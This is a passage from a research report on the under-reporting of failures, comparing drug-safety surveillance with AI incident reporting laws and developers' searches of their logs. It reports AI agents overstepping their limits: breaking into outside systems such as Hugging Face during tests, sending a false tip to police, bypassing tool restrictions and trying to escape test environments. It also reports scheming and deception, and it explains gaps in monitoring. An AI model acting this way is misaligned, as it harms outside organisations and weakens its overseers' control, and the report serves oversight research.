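The share of cases that people report can also change while the harm stays the same. Publicity, such as an official warning, news coverage or a lawsuit, can cause a rise in reports, which is called stimulated reporting. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed in the 2012 study said their own data were sometimes hard to interpret, because a jump in reports could mean more harm or better reporting.

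One well-measured example is the reporting of rhabdomyolysis, a rare and dangerous breakdown of muscle, in people taking statins. In *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*, McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008) estimated the number of cases by multiplying the rate of hospital admissions for the condition, taken from a population study, by national statin use. The FDA had received reports of about 5% of the expected cases for atorvastatin, 14% for simvastatin and 31% for cerivastatin.

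Publicity accounted for much of the high figure for cerivastatin. After a warning letter about the drug went out to doctors, the estimated share of its cases that reached the FDA rose from 14.8% to 35.0%. Even if the drug, its use and the harm it did had stayed the same, this increase would have multiplied the number of reports by 2.4. An analyst who saw only the reports could have concluded that cerivastatin was becoming more dangerous.

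Such surges may be the exception. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, compared reports on 100 drugs before and after the FDA issued an alert about them. For 43 of the drugs, they could also compare reports before and after a "sham alert", an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least half over the next two quarters after seven of the 43 real alerts and seven of the sham ones. The researchers found clear surges for a few drugs, and they list earlier studies from several countries that also found surges. But most of those studies looked at one drug or a small group, often after a prominent scare.

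One weakness of the comparison is that Hoffman and colleagues counted total reports, not reports per patient. If an alert leads doctors to prescribe a drug less, the number of cases falls, and a steady number of reports could then hide a higher probability that each case is reported. Four of the five researchers also worked for AdverseEvents, a company with its own platform for analysing FDA reports, so they had a commercial interest in the quality of the data. Even so, the sham alerts show that reports often rise without publicity, so publicity can't be assumed to explain every rise.

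Novelty may have a similar effect. The "Weber effect" is the claim that reports about a drug peak early in its life and then decline, perhaps because doctors watch a new drug more closely. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues looked for this pattern in 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 (*The Weber Effect*, 2014). In their later paper on alerts, they cite the result as evidence that the effect matters less than it used to. Where the effect occurs, a fall in reports in a product's third or fourth year is weak evidence that the product has become safer.

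### Why regulators look for signals

Drug regulators know all this and use the reports accordingly. The FDA warns users of its public database that the reports can't be used to estimate how often a reaction occurs. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes a disclaimer that also rules out using the reports alone to track changes over time or to compare products.

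The reports can provide a signal, which the FDA defines as information that suggests a new link between a product and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and is credible enough to justify further work. Agency staff then read the individual cases, look for other explanations and may turn to studies of defined groups of patients. If the evidence still supports the link, the agency can change the drug's label, warn doctors or require new trials.

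A few good reports can be enough to raise a safety signal, so a reporting system that misses most cases can still produce one. Suppose a drug causes 100 cases of liver failure and each has an independent 6% chance of being reported. The chance of at least one report is 99.8%, and the chance of at least three is about 94%. A regulator who receives six reports has good reason to investigate, but can't tell from them how many cases occurred. Six reports could come from about 33 cases if the reporting rate is 18%, or from 300 if it is 2%, and both rates are within the range that Hazell and Shakir found to be typical.

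Analysts also search for signals without knowing how many people took a drug. In a disproportionality analysis, they compare the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain reaction with the share for other drugs. If liver failure appears in 4% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about the rest, the difference should be investigated. Under-reporting doesn't distort this comparison if it affects all reactions and all drugs equally. A news story linking one drug to liver failure would break that condition by prompting more reports of that reaction to that drug.

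Signal-finding is slow, though. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues cite research in which, seven years after a drug's approval, a standard reference book for doctors listed only half of the serious reactions that were discovered late. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a drug is safe. If the drug in the example above had caused ten cases instead of 100, the chance of receiving no reports would have been 54%.

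### How far the comparison with AI holds

The 94% figure does not apply to AI. It describes health professionals reporting physical illness on official forms, and the rate varies so much within medicine that it would be of little use anyway. A developer with 200 complaints who used the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's range would estimate between 1,100 and 10,000 failures. The reasons for under-reporting are more likely to apply to AI. Chatbot users can also be busy, unsure whether the product was at fault, or convinced that one complaint would change nothing.

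AI developers can often count uses more easily than drug makers can. The FDA lists uncertainty about how many people were exposed to a drug among the reasons why the frequency of reports is unreliable. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count every conversation, so it has an exact denominator for the rate of reported failures, although the numerator still omits failures that nobody reported. When other people run the model on their own machines, the company may not know the number of conversations either.

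Complete logs are a greater advantage. To find the harm that hospital staff had not reported, HHS OIG had to obtain patients' records and pay nurses and doctors to read them. A developer that stores conversations can draw an audit sample whenever it likes, and can run an automatic grader over far more of them than people could read. So a developer with full logs has less excuse than a drug maker for relying on complaints. (Where nobody can draw such a sample, there are ways to estimate the missing cases from the overlap between incomplete lists.)

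The hospital reviewers could find harm because the medical records described what happened to patients after treatment, but a chatbot's log usually ends with the last message. If someone follows bad advice about a medicine and falls ill the next day, the log may contain the advice but no mention of the illness. Logs are therefore good for finding failures that are visible in the output, such as an invented court case, and much worse for finding failures defined by the harm they cause.

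The same distinction affects how hard it is to establish causation. A patient who develops a rash after taking a drug might have developed it anyway, and the FDA stresses that a report does not prove the drug was the cause. If a stored reply cites an invented court case, no one needs to establish whether the AI caused the failure, because the reply itself is the failure. When a user harms themselves after months of talking to a chatbot, determining whether the chatbot was the cause is at least as hard as it is for a drug.

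Drugs usually reach patients through a doctor or a pharmacist, who has some training in side effects, sees many patients and knows where to send a report. Most people who use a chatbot have nobody in that role. Even if they recognise an error, they may not know that anyone wants to hear about it. On the other hand, pressing a button below a reply takes much less effort than finding and completing a medical reporting form. The reporting probability for a noticed error could therefore be higher or lower than in medicine. It probably also differs between a feedback button, which informs the developer, and a public incident database, which the user has to seek out.

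Finally, a tablet normally has the same active ingredient from year to year, so a regulator can add up reports over a long period. One AI product name can cover a series of different models, and the developer can also change the instructions and tools around a model without telling users. Ten reports over a year might describe one lasting fault or several that the developer has already fixed, and nobody can tell which without a version number on each report. An estimate of a can also go out of date, because training can make a model's errors harder to notice, as Wen and colleagues' experiment showed. A developer who measured ascertainment on last year's model would have to measure it again on this year's.

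## Voluntary and mandatory reporting of AI incidents

AI has no counterpart yet to the national systems that collect reports of drug reactions. Most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from news stories, volunteers and researchers. The laws that require companies to report them are recent and cover few failures.

### Databases built from news and submissions

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three public databases and counted 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports into events. The monitor also lists hazards, in which nobody has yet come to harm, so the researchers had to remove those. The other 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar hand-curated collection.

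Anyone can submit an entry to the AI Incident Database, and the harm only has to be alleged. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database encourages submissions by ranking contributors on a leaderboard. One active volunteer can therefore raise a month's count even if nothing about AI has changed.

All three collections depend on journalists. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the collections miss incidents without media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs add in *Scheming in the wild* (2026) that reporters favour novel, emotional or deadly events. Journalists are therefore less likely to cover a coding agent that quietly deletes a customer's files.

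Two newer collections try to get closer to the failures themselves. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, for events involving AI agents. They found 602 candidates, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records. Each has a source and a supporting quotation, and the registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible:

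| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| The system failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or vendor disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved real harm. That share depends heavily on how much security researchers publish. If they had published twice as many demonstrations with the same results, it would have been 33%, even though the agents in use would have been no less dangerous.

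The registry could also mislead someone who wanted to know whether autonomy makes agents riskier. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 54% of the records of fully autonomous agents involved real harm, against 8% for assistants. But 33 of the 59 records of fully autonomous agents describe attacks or failures in the field, compared with 7 of the 83 for assistants. Nearly all the rest are vulnerabilities and demonstrations that hurt nobody. Kumar and colleagues say outright that their counts cannot support estimates of how often agents fail, which vendor is riskier or which safeguards work. Safeguards that hold, they point out, seldom get into any report. (Their employer sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest.)

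Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's users or developers do not share. They collected more than 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as lying to a user or getting round a safeguard. Dividing 698 by 183,420 would not give a failure rate, because the researchers chose the posts by searching for words associated with scheming. Someone also had to notice the behaviour and post it, so cases where a system successfully deceived its user would be missing.

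The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. More discussion therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole rise in incidents, but wider use of agents might.

### Incidents that companies do not mention to investors

Companies may not report an AI failure in their own filings even when it is already public. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, could link 307 of the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to companies listed in the United States. They searched the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the 12 months after each incident. Companies disclosed four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) as identifiable events. In three more cases, the company disclosed a legal consequence without identifying the incident. For 278 of the remaining 300, the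 filings contained general language about AI risk, but only 84 of those passages matched both the technology and the harm.

All 307 incidents were already public, so the companies' silence to investors reflects a very low reporting probability, r, for one kind of record, not whether anyone had noticed the failures. The silence also doesn't show that the companies broke the law. They must tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot reply is unlikely to affect the share price of Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the incidents. The few disclosures mostly concerned money and legal proceedings, including losses of about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise. More severe incidents were not detectably more likely to be disclosed, but seven disclosures are too few to settle whether severity matters.

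Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same with a larger sample, in which companies reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. The two studies share some incidents, so they are only partly independent. In the larger sample, companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of technical failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

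### What the law requires in December 2026

Several laws now require that AI incidents be reported to a government. Sidhu and colleagues describe the main terms of these laws, as do Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |
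| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
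| White House statement, 9 October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately |

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under it since August 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so the article will cover little until then. Reports under Article 73 will go to the authorities, not the public.

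California's definition has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
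- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the last part covers an event in which nobody has yet come to harm.

The White House statement came from a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then put an official in charge of designing a process for such reports. Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. The statement is therefore better read as a political instruction than as a legal duty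 with a defined threshold.

Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices in mid-October that define incidents much more broadly than any of the laws do. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Cases in which an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions do not count, because the attacker is the primary cause.

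### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an early test of these rules. California officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold, and the state's definition may explain why. The breach led to no death or injury, so the parts on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply, and it fell far short of a catastrophe. The part on deception comes closest, but a developer could argue that the exception for tests applies because the agents were taking part in a security evaluation. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, blames the governor's veto of an earlier, broader bill.

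OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding, and the Act's definition arguably excludes a hack without serious harm. The same event could therefore count as a reported incident in the EU but not in California. It would probably not count in New York or Illinois next year either, since those states use essentially the same definition as California.

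California's attorney general also opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and followed it with a subpoena, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November the state sued OpenAI over a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

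### Would a duty to report make the count complete?

Making reporting compulsory is a natural response to patchy voluntary records. But even if developers must report every serious failure, a year without reports means a year without serious failures only if developers notice each failure, it fits the legal definition, they classify it correctly, and staying silent would be worse for them than disclosing it.

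Firms do not always notice their models' failures. During testing in July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, and a deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten that part. If the tip had been reportable in California, the 15 days would have begun in late September, and Anthropic could have met the deadline more than two months after the event. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer may never learn of a failure. For this reason, Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain.

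The definitions exclude most of the incidents that have alarmed governments. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the American state laws. These breakouts include the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent's break-in to a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and Google's Gemini hacking three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. A complete register under SB 53 could omit all of them, so a register with no critical safety incidents would not show that there had been no loss of control. The laws also apply only to developers of models above a certain scale. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on training compute are a poor guide to the danger of agents, which depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them.

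Even when an event might be reportable, the firm has to decide whether it is. California's provision on deception depends on whether the event showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company that would have to report is the first to judge this. Honest people can also disagree about such questions. Kumar and colleagues had no reporting duty to avoid, yet they marked the AI's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. HHS OIG found that hospital staff sometimes misjudge their reporting rules too. Firms can err in the other direction and report events when the law does not require it, as OpenAI may have done with its notice to the EU.

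The cost of disclosure is harder to measure, but a simple model shows when a fine is large enough to matter. Let D be what a firm expects to lose by disclosing a failure, in lawsuits and lost customers. If it stays silent, there is a chance q that outsiders find out anyway, in which case it loses D and also pays a fine, F. Silence is then cheaper on average whenever

q × (D + F) < D, or q < D / (D + F)

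SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. If disclosing an incident would cost $10 million, a firm that cared only about money would gain from silence unless the chance of exposure were above 91%. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a firm with a turnover of $10 billion. With that fine, the firm would gain from silence only if the chance of exposure were below about 3%. This calculation leaves out the extra loss of trust when a cover-up fails, which would make silence less attractive under either law.

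Companies' reporting has been mixed. Anthropic told the US government that one of its models, which was supposed to practise on a copy of a visa form, had filed 20 incomplete applications on the real website. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let METR investigate it. But OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google told the public about the Gemini hacks after almost two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI still faced an investigation and a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach despite its openness, but the victim already knew of the breach, so silence might not have prevented either.

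GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that the agents had breached. The mandatory systems may also have received reports, since such reports can be confidential. An outsider therefore cannot treat the lack of published mandatory reports as evidence of safety.

A duty to report can be worthwhile even when some incidents go unreported. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after mine operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. A duty to report can also give investigators a reason to ask questions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious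 incidents.

### A working mandate: AI medical devices

American rules on medical devices have imposed a broader reporting duty for years. A manufacturer must report to the FDA, normally within 30 days, when it learns of information that reasonably suggests its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The duty therefore covers some near misses and does not require proof of cause. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

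Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on about 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. They found fewer than 1,000 reports, nearly all of them about a handful of products. Many reports had blank fields. Most of the devices therefore had few or no reports after years of mandatory reporting.

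Some of those devices may be very safe. But the reporting system suits devices that break, and Babic and colleagues point out that it handles gradual faults badly, such as a model losing accuracy because its patients no longer resemble those in its training data. Suppose a tool for reading scans used to miss 5% of tumours and now misses 8%. Each missed tumour looks like the errors the tool always made, and no doctor sees enough of them to notice the change. The manufacturer never hears of a malfunction, so it has nothing to report. Babic and colleagues concluded that the system was insufficient for assessing the safety of these devices.

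### When the law rewards not looking

A reporting duty that begins when a firm learns of an incident can discourage the firm from looking for incidents. Each incident that a developer finds in its logs may start a reporting deadline and create a document that a regulator or plaintiff can later demand. A developer that never searches its logs avoids both. Hoefer notes that a candid report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what an opponent in court would want. Matias and Zhang make the related point that New York's law gives some firms an incentive to avoid reporting.

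Suppose that two developers each have 100 reportable incidents a year. One searches carefully, finds 60 and reports them all. The other relies on complaints, learns of only five and reports those. Both have obeyed the law, but judged by the number of reports, the careful developer appears 12 times as dangerous.

So far, this argument rests on incentives rather than direct evidence that any AI developer has chosen not to look for faults. Developers have good reasons to look, since an undetected fault can grow into a disaster or drive customers away. After the Hugging Face breach, several searched their own records and disclosed what they found. Still, a regulator needs some assurance that a firm was looking before treating a low incident count as good news.

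GovAI's proposals would change these incentives in several ways, including by piloting safe harbours, which protect a firm from some legal consequences of what it reports early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests similar protection from liability, along with a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and recover in stages if they take part in good faith. In the model above, a safe harbour lowers D. It also removes one reason not to search, but it doesn't give firms a reason to search.

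People disagree about how much protection firms need. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that reporting could open firms to litigation. A representative of the Future Society, a policy non-profit, replies in the same article that a well-designed system would reduce that risk, because firms in court have to show that they acted reasonably. Protection may also make it harder for victims to win compensation if they cannot use a firm's own account of the failure as evidence.

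GovAI would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The law would then cover events like the Hugging Face breach. The voluntary federal practices already define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A lower threshold leaves firms less room to argue that an event was not serious enough to report, but the line between a near miss and a harmless event is harder to draw. An agent that tries a forbidden command and is blocked might have been close to causing a breach or nowhere near it. If firms draw that line differently, their counts of near misses will differ even when their systems behave alike.

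Record-keeping rules more directly address the problem of firms not looking for failures. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, and the federal practices include keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. A firm that ignores its logs then takes a greater risk, because an investigator can later show what the firm would have found. More reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which GovAI also calls for, would have a similar effect. A company that suffers an attack could identify the source itself, which would raise q, the chance that an incident is exposed even if the developer stays silent. However, storing user conversations for a long time threatens privacy, and the logs are useful only if somebody reads them.

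Outside investigators can do that reading. GovAI proposes that they examine all sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It says the voluntary investigations so far produced useful lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. But an investigator called in after a known incident will mostly learn more about that incident. To find failures the firm overlooked, someone independent would also have to search records from ordinary days.

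### Confidential reporting, as in aviation

Some safety specialists would rely less on mandatory reporting. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. They found that few systems aim both to learn from failures and to hold people accountable, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People are more open with an organisation that cannot punish them. In American aviation, pilots and other staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff.

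Voluntary reporting can capture a large share of incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA, under a mainly voluntary system. In the median study of drug reactions, about 6% were reported to the authorities. The FAA's main reporting system supplied most of the collision reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources.

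Bird strikes are an unusually favourable case for voluntary reporting, though. The crew often hears the impact, a mechanic can find the remains, and nobody is to blame. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent might be a server crash, whereas a model that evades its controls may embarrass the people who built it. The 91% shows that a voluntary scheme can achieve a high r where d is already high, but it gives little reason to expect a high r for silent errors.

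Confidential reporting in aviation does not produce failure rates either. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says its own reports cannot show how often events happen or establish a stable trend. The reports are useful because they describe how things go wrong, including mistakes that harmed nobody and that no inspector would have seen. Aviation also requires accidents to be reported, has independent investigators examine them, and uses flight recorders, which preserve evidence whether or not the crew wants to talk.

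AI companies have the beginnings of a voluntary reporting system. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other firms have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how they use the agreement were unclear. The non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Such schemes may well help engineers avoid one another's mistakes, but they cannot reassure outsiders, who have no way to tell whether a forum has received hundreds of reports or none.

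Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Each channel may catch what another misses. A user can report harm that the developer's monitors did not detect, and an engineer can describe a near miss that no law covers. But the combined total would mix events with very different chances of being reported, and would rise whenever a new channel opened.

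## How the number of known incidents depends on the search for them

A record can be empty because nobody has searched for incidents, or because somebody has searched and found none. A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on which records the searchers covered, what they looked for and how often they would miss an incident.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI developers and testers searched records that they had barely examined before. Some serious incidents had gone unnoticed for months, even though these organisations had stored detailed transcripts of what their models did and employed people who could interpret them. A record can therefore be quite incomplete even under fairly good conditions. The events described here arose almost entirely in testing and internal use, and many of the models ran without the safeguards of released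 products, so they aren't evidence of how often a released chatbot or agent fails.

### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar events (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which had attacked the same organisation. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the stored transcripts for about three months before the search began.

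Nobody else had reported the incidents. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner company that supplied the tests, knew that a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. In one incident, a public software registry automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after a model uploaded it, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own search.

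Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains part of the delay. Before July the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. If the sample had been one run in ten, even a perfect reviewer would have had only a 47% chance of seeing any of the six runs (1 − 0.9⁶). Random sampling works well for measuring common failures but can easily miss very rare ones.

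The July search was incomplete too. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently, Anthropic found a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the July search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the omission to the volume of transcripts and the wish to disclose quickly, which had led the company to rely on an AI agent for the search. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A better method of judging transcripts would not have found this incident in July, because the search did not cover the set that contained it.

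Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, which included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as logs from the environments in which it trains models. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

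| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic had searched | Known intrusions into outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before 23 July | Generally a sample of test transcripts | 0 |
| 24 July | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | 3 |
| August | Also a set of transcripts that the July search had missed | 4 |
| 9 September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 |

All four intrusions happened before Anthropic began searching, so the number of known intrusions rose from zero to four only because of the search. The last search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the July one but found no additional severe incidents, which is some evidence that few remained to be found.

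The rate of intrusions changed far more than the count. Six runs in 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000. Seven runs, including the one from January, in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, which is roughly 3,000 times lower. The rate fell without any model becoming safer, because Anthropic had added many transcripts of other kinds of work, much of which presumably gave a model little reason or opportunity to break into anything. Estimating how often models do this in misconfigured cybersecurity tests requires the number of such tests, not the total number of transcripts.

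### What finding the same four incidents again can prove

The four known incidents served as a small test of the last search, which found all of them. Call the search's sensitivity s: the chance that it finds an incident that is in the transcripts. If it finds each incident independently with probability s, the chance of finding all four is s⁴. Setting that chance to 5% gives a lower bound on s at 95% confidence:

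s⁴ = 0.05

s = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

So even a search that re-finds all four known incidents could miss about half of all incidents. The calculation is the same as for the zero-failure bound, with four known incidents in place of n uses and a missed incident in place of a failure. To show with the same confidence that a search finds at least 90% of incidents, the searchers would have to re-find 29 out of 29 known incidents.

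A search with a sensitivity of 0.47 would still be useful because, although it would miss a single further incident 53% of the time, it would miss all of five further incidents only about 4% of the time. On these assumptions, Anthropic's result makes a large number of similar undiscovered intrusions unlikely, but one or two remain quite possible.

The assumptions are too generous, though. Anthropic designed the last search after studying the four incidents, and looked for something they had in common, access to the internet. All four also came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, and in each the model had been mistakenly connected to the internet. A method that finds one of them will therefore probably find the others. In the extreme case, where the search was bound to find all four or none, the four successes count as one, and the lower bound on s falls from 0.47 to 0.05.

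The four cases also do not show whether the search would find other kinds of incidents. If a model had damaged something without leaving any sign of internet access, the initial scan would not have flagged the transcript, and Claude would not have reviewed it. The reviewing stage can also fail. When Anthropic re-tested its monitoring tools on the known incidents, one type of monitor missed one of them. A fairer test would use incidents that the designers of the search had not seen, which is one of several ways to estimate how many failures a search has missed.

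Anthropic at least published enough detail for outsiders to make these criticisms. METR (2026) wrote at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A scan is better than none, but the statement did not include the number of runs or any measure of what the scan could detect, so readers had little basis for judging how much to rely on it. METR described the scan as a first step and promised a fuller account.

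### Where the severity threshold is set

Anthropic's September result covered only cases about as bad as the four intrusions, or worse. A month later, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further events that Anthropic judged "significantly less severe". Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or payment, and bypassed the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and said that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world effect.

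The September and October statements are consistent, because they use different thresholds. But anyone who remembered the September statement only as "Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents" would have a false idea of how often its models misbehave.

Anthropic detected July's false tip to the Philadelphia police only after it had published the result of the large search. The search may not have covered that transcript, may have covered it and missed the event, or may have ranked the event below the threshold. These explanations have very different implications for the quality of the search, but the published count of four is consistent with all three.

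The number of known incidents also rises when less serious events are counted. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said that these included both failed and successful attempts, and that most were not known to have caused real-world harm. In some cases the testers had been trying to make the model misbehave. The incidents came from internal testing and "the real world", but the article gives no separate count for public deployment.

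Tens of thousands of incidents is less surprising given the amount of testing. Mills notes that developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. She cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs designed to make the task impossible without escaping. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. A developer that ran twice as many of these tests on the same model would have twice as many incidents to investigate.

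Public lists are far shorter. In mid-2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contained 44 cases in which an agent had clearly acted against its user's intention. METR's 44, Anthropic's four and the tens of thousands in the Axios article cover different models and periods and use different severity thresholds, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of severity alone.

Suppose a developer's search finds 10,000 attempts to get round a restriction. Of these, 500 succeed, 50 of the successes affect an outside organisation, and four of those 50 are break-ins. The developer could truthfully publish any of the four numbers. If it published only break-ins one year and all successes that affected outside organisations the next, its count would rise from four to 50 even if its models behaved the same way in both years.

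The number of known incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, and one of them reached 15 outside computers. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a model had written improper instructions into its own summaries of earlier work. OpenAI had identified 27 such summaries but counted them as one incident.

An incident's category can change even when everybody agrees on the facts. In July, Anthropic regarded its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had described their surroundings as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour misaligned. A list of alignment failures would probably have left out all three incidents in July and included them in September.

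### More searchers and later discoveries

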